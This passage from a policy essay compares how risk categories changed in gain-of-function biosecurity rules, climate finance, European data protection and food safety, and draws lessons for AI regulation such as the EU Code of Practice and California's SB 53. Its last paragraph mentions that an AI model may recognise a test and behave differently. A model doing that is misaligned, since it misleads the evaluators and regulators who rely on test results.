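| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhance the agent's harmful consequences |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Make it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread |
| Change which hosts it infects | Change which hosts or tissues it infects |
| Turn an agent into a weapon, for instance by stabilising it or synthesising smallpox | Split between the entry on stability and a new one on recreating extinct agents |
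| No entry | Make a population more susceptible |

The route between the two was less direct. Under the government's first general policy, in 2012, a project qualified for special review only if it combined one of seven similar effects with one of 15 listed agents. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* traces the 15 to an existing register of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Requiring a listed agent narrowed the category sharply. For example, the virus that causes SARS was not on the list, so a scientist could have made it more contagious without triggering the policy.

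In 2016 an advisory board proposed defining the riskiest research as work likely to produce a pathogen that spreads widely and makes many people seriously ill, whatever microbe the scientist started with. Government guidance adopted this approach the following year. Gerald Epstein (2025) calls the change a significant advance in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

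Under the better definition, the health department reviewed only four projects in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the term or most of this research was escaping review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring. The same doubt applies to AI rules under which a company itself decides whether a risk is systemic.

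The harm that people worried about also changed. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observed that the debate had largely moved from biosecurity (preventing misuse) to biosafety (preventing accidents). A year earlier, American government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The Fink committee had singled out certain experiments because of terrorism, but people now worried that the same experiments could lead to leaks. In AI, by contrast, the first official list concentrated on misuse.

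The term "gain of function" also caused confusion because people used it in different ways. To a biologist, it can mean any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the government had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, which Anthony Fauci, who headed the agency for infectious diseases, denied. Epstein traces this part of their dispute to the definition. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that the policy required officials to review. "Systemic risk" could cause similar disputes because the term has a different meaning in banking than in AI regulation.

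A 2024 policy merged the earlier ones and widened the definition. But it omitted the principle Epstein considers most important, that scientists should not build a pandemic pathogen unless it could credibly cause a pandemic anyway, and he finds the omission hard to explain. The policy also referred only to modifying a "pathogen", so it might not have covered a scientist who made a harmless microbe dangerous. The Fink report had explicitly included that case.

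The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the president issued an order the day before. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (Gillum, 2025) reports that the order rescinded the policy and halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order set a 120-day deadline for a replacement, but the replacement took more than a year.

Under the 2026 policy, the government will not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The Fink committee had wanted experts to discuss the same kinds of experiment, so the category now has much stronger consequences, but it is no easier to apply. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* reports that both scientists and officials struggled to apply the 2025 order's similar criteria consistently. The American Society for Microbiology,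 quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objects that the categories are broad enough to hold back work on future outbreaks.

A small, specialised tool for designing pathogens could fall outside both the policy and AI laws. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as writing this kind of software, unless a country or organisation on an American list of concern takes part. It applies once scientists propose to make what the software has designed. AI laws cover models that help with biological weapons, but such a tool would probably fall below California's computing threshold, and it is not a general-purpose model in the EU's sense.

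### Climate finance

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave climate finance its best-known categories in a speech to insurers. Carney (2015), in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, named three ways in which climate change could threaten financial stability:

- physical risks, from events such as floods and storms
- liability risks, if people who have suffered losses from climate change seek compensation from those they hold responsible
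- transition risks, if investments lose value as the economy moves away from carbon.

Carney also chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international body that then set up a task force on what companies should disclose. The task force's 2017 recommendations had only two main categories, physical and transition. It moved lawsuits into the transition category, as part of an entry on "policy and legal" risks. The international reporting standard IFRS S2 (2023) has the same two categories and also puts legal risk under transition. Carney's *A transition in thinking and action* (2018) still listed all three categories.

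Suppose a flooded coastal town sues an oil company over its past emissions. Carney's scheme classes the suit as a liability risk, but the two-part scheme makes it a transition risk, although the damage is physical and the town might win even if the transition went smoothly. Merging liability risk into transition risk hides a difference between them. Carney expected an early and predictable transition to reduce the financial shock, but no transition can cancel claims for past emissions. NGFS's *Climate-related litigation*, from a network of central banks and supervisors, treats such cases as a sub-category of both physical and transition risks.

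The merger was defensible in 2017, since Carney himself had conceded that climate lawsuits had mostly failed so far. Wetzer, Stuart-Smith and Dibley argue in *Climate risk assessments must engage with the law* that assessments built on the two remaining categories are no longer accurate, because legal action substantially changes how climate risk is distributed among companies, governments and the public. Companies that follow the standards still have to consider lawsuits, but under a sub-heading rather than as a separate category.

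Climate risk categories were then absorbed further into existing ones. According to the TCFD Knowledge Hub, a Basel Committee report found that banks can capture climate risks in their traditional categories, such as credit, market and operational risk. NGFS's *Report on microprudential supervision of climate-related litigation risks* likewise points supervisors to existing banking and insurance rules. Basel 2 counts legal risk as operational risk, so liability risk, one of Carney's three categories, may end up within operational risk, which itself began as a catch-all for risks that fit no other banking category.

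Carney's larger worry changed more than his categories did. He was concerned about the whole financial system, and about damage that would come too late for today's executives, politicians and central bankers to have a reason to prevent it. The task force asked each company to voluntarily report its own risks. In a 2019 speech on the Bank for International Settlements website, Carney said that the financial firms supporting the task force managed almost $110 trillion. But even a complete set of company reports would not show what happens if investors everywhere sell the same assets at once.

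### Data protection as a check

European data protection law is a useful comparison because it started from a right rather than a list of dangers drawn up by experts. Under the 1995 directive, companies generally had to notify a regulator before they processed personal data. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, dropped that duty and instead requires companies to assess the impact themselves if their processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Milda Macenaite called the shift towards risk the "riskification" of European data protection law.

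Some of the same changes appear in data protection law. The GDPR names three kinds of processing that always need an assessment, including large-scale monitoring of public places, and requires national regulators to publish longer lists. A recital describes the harms more broadly, including discrimination and damage to reputation. Lists and paperwork therefore seem to come more from how regulation works than from anything peculiar to AI or the people who study it.

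But the original right still exists alongside the procedure. Someone whose data a company has misused can complain to a regulator or claim compensation, even if the company's assessment was flawless. California's SB 53 gives the public no such recourse, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

### Which changes recur?

The most consistent change was in scale, with regulators ending up applying each category to a single factory, bank, research project or company's accounts. They did this because somebody has to carry out a duty, but any risk that depends on relations between organisations tends to drop out. AI fits this pattern closely, since both the Code of Practice and California's law cover one developer's models at a time. Finance has a partial remedy in the European Systemic Risk Board, and the nearest equivalent in the AI Act is the scientific panel.

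Lists are nearly as common, but biosecurity shows that they aren't always permanent. The United States moved away from its list of 15 agents because a new pathogen could be dangerous without being on it. California did the opposite when it replaced SB 1047's open category of "other grave harms" with a closed list in SB 53. If AI law follows the same path as biosecurity, California may keep that list until a serious incident falls outside it.

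Regulators also fold awkward categories into tidier ones, as the climate task force did with liability. The Code's drafters did the same with automated AI research and lost part of it, whereas the climate standards kept an entry for lawsuits. Operational risk is the exception, because regulators separated it from a residual group of risks. It had the support of a profession and carried a capital charge, which suggests that an awkward category needs more than a good argument to remain separate.

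Vagueness can help a term spread. Power thought that the difficulty of defining operational risk added to its importance, because so many groups could find their own concerns in it. *Building a boundary object* makes a similar argument about the mathematical methods of modern financial risk management. It argues that they succeeded mainly because they helped groups that understood them differently to communicate and organise their work, and less because they were accurate. Vagueness probably also added to the appeal of "systemic risk" in the AI Act, but it causes problems later, when a company has to work out what the term requires.

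All five fields turned an idea about causes into a documented procedure. Whether the procedure still reflects that idea seems to depend on what the documents record. A cannery's log shows whether the soup got hot enough to be safe. A bank's risk score or a company's account of its own governance is much further from the source of harm, so paperwork can start to replace results, as it did in American employment law. The Code of Practice is closer to HACCP than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it requires tests of the model itself and its risk tiers resemble HACCP's critical limits. But companies choose their own tiers with far less evidence than the decades of experiments that support the 121°C figure in canning.

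### Where the comparison fails

AI rules came unusually fast, so their drafters had little time to find out which categories worked. The AI Act became law little more than a year after the paper on dangerous capabilities. A general policy followed the Fink list only after eight years and an outcry over experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. The American seafood rule came 24 years after HACCP was presented publicly, though regulators had applied similar thinking to canned food in 1973 after a botulism scare.

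They also had few incidents to learn from, as did people in some of the other fields. Banks had almost no data on the frauds that could destroy them, and nobody has a long record of pandemics that started in laboratories. But food regulators had records of outbreaks, and Carney could tell insurers that their inflation-adjusted losses from weather had risen from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion.

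Regulated companies helped write the lists in other fields too. Pillsbury helped invent HACCP, and Basel 2's definition of operational risk drew on a report by banking trade associations. The virologists behind the bird flu experiments joined colleagues in announcing a voluntary pause in such research, and they announced its end a year later. In AI, however, outside testers depend more on the company. They usually need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and sometimes need its staff to interpret the results, whereas a public laboratory can test a can of soup without the manufacturer's help.

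The four cases are also a biased sample, because each became important enough for somebody to study, and ideas that vanish leave much less evidence. They therefore cannot show how often expert categories disappear, as the competitive half of structural risk did in most AI texts. Two of the cases are also imperfect matches. HACCP is more a method than a category, and regulators and banks largely created the category of operational risk, which had no earlier scholarly definition for comparison.

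The biggest difference from food safety is that an AI model may recognise a test and act differently, which bacteria cannot do. Pillsbury's engineers turned to controlling the process because they could not rely on testing the finished food, and that reasoning applies even more strongly to a model whose test results might be misleading. The Code calls for some checks during development. But nobody has yet found a training step that prevents misalignment as dependably as cooking prevents botulism, so regulators have no equivalent of a minimum cooking temperature to write into law.
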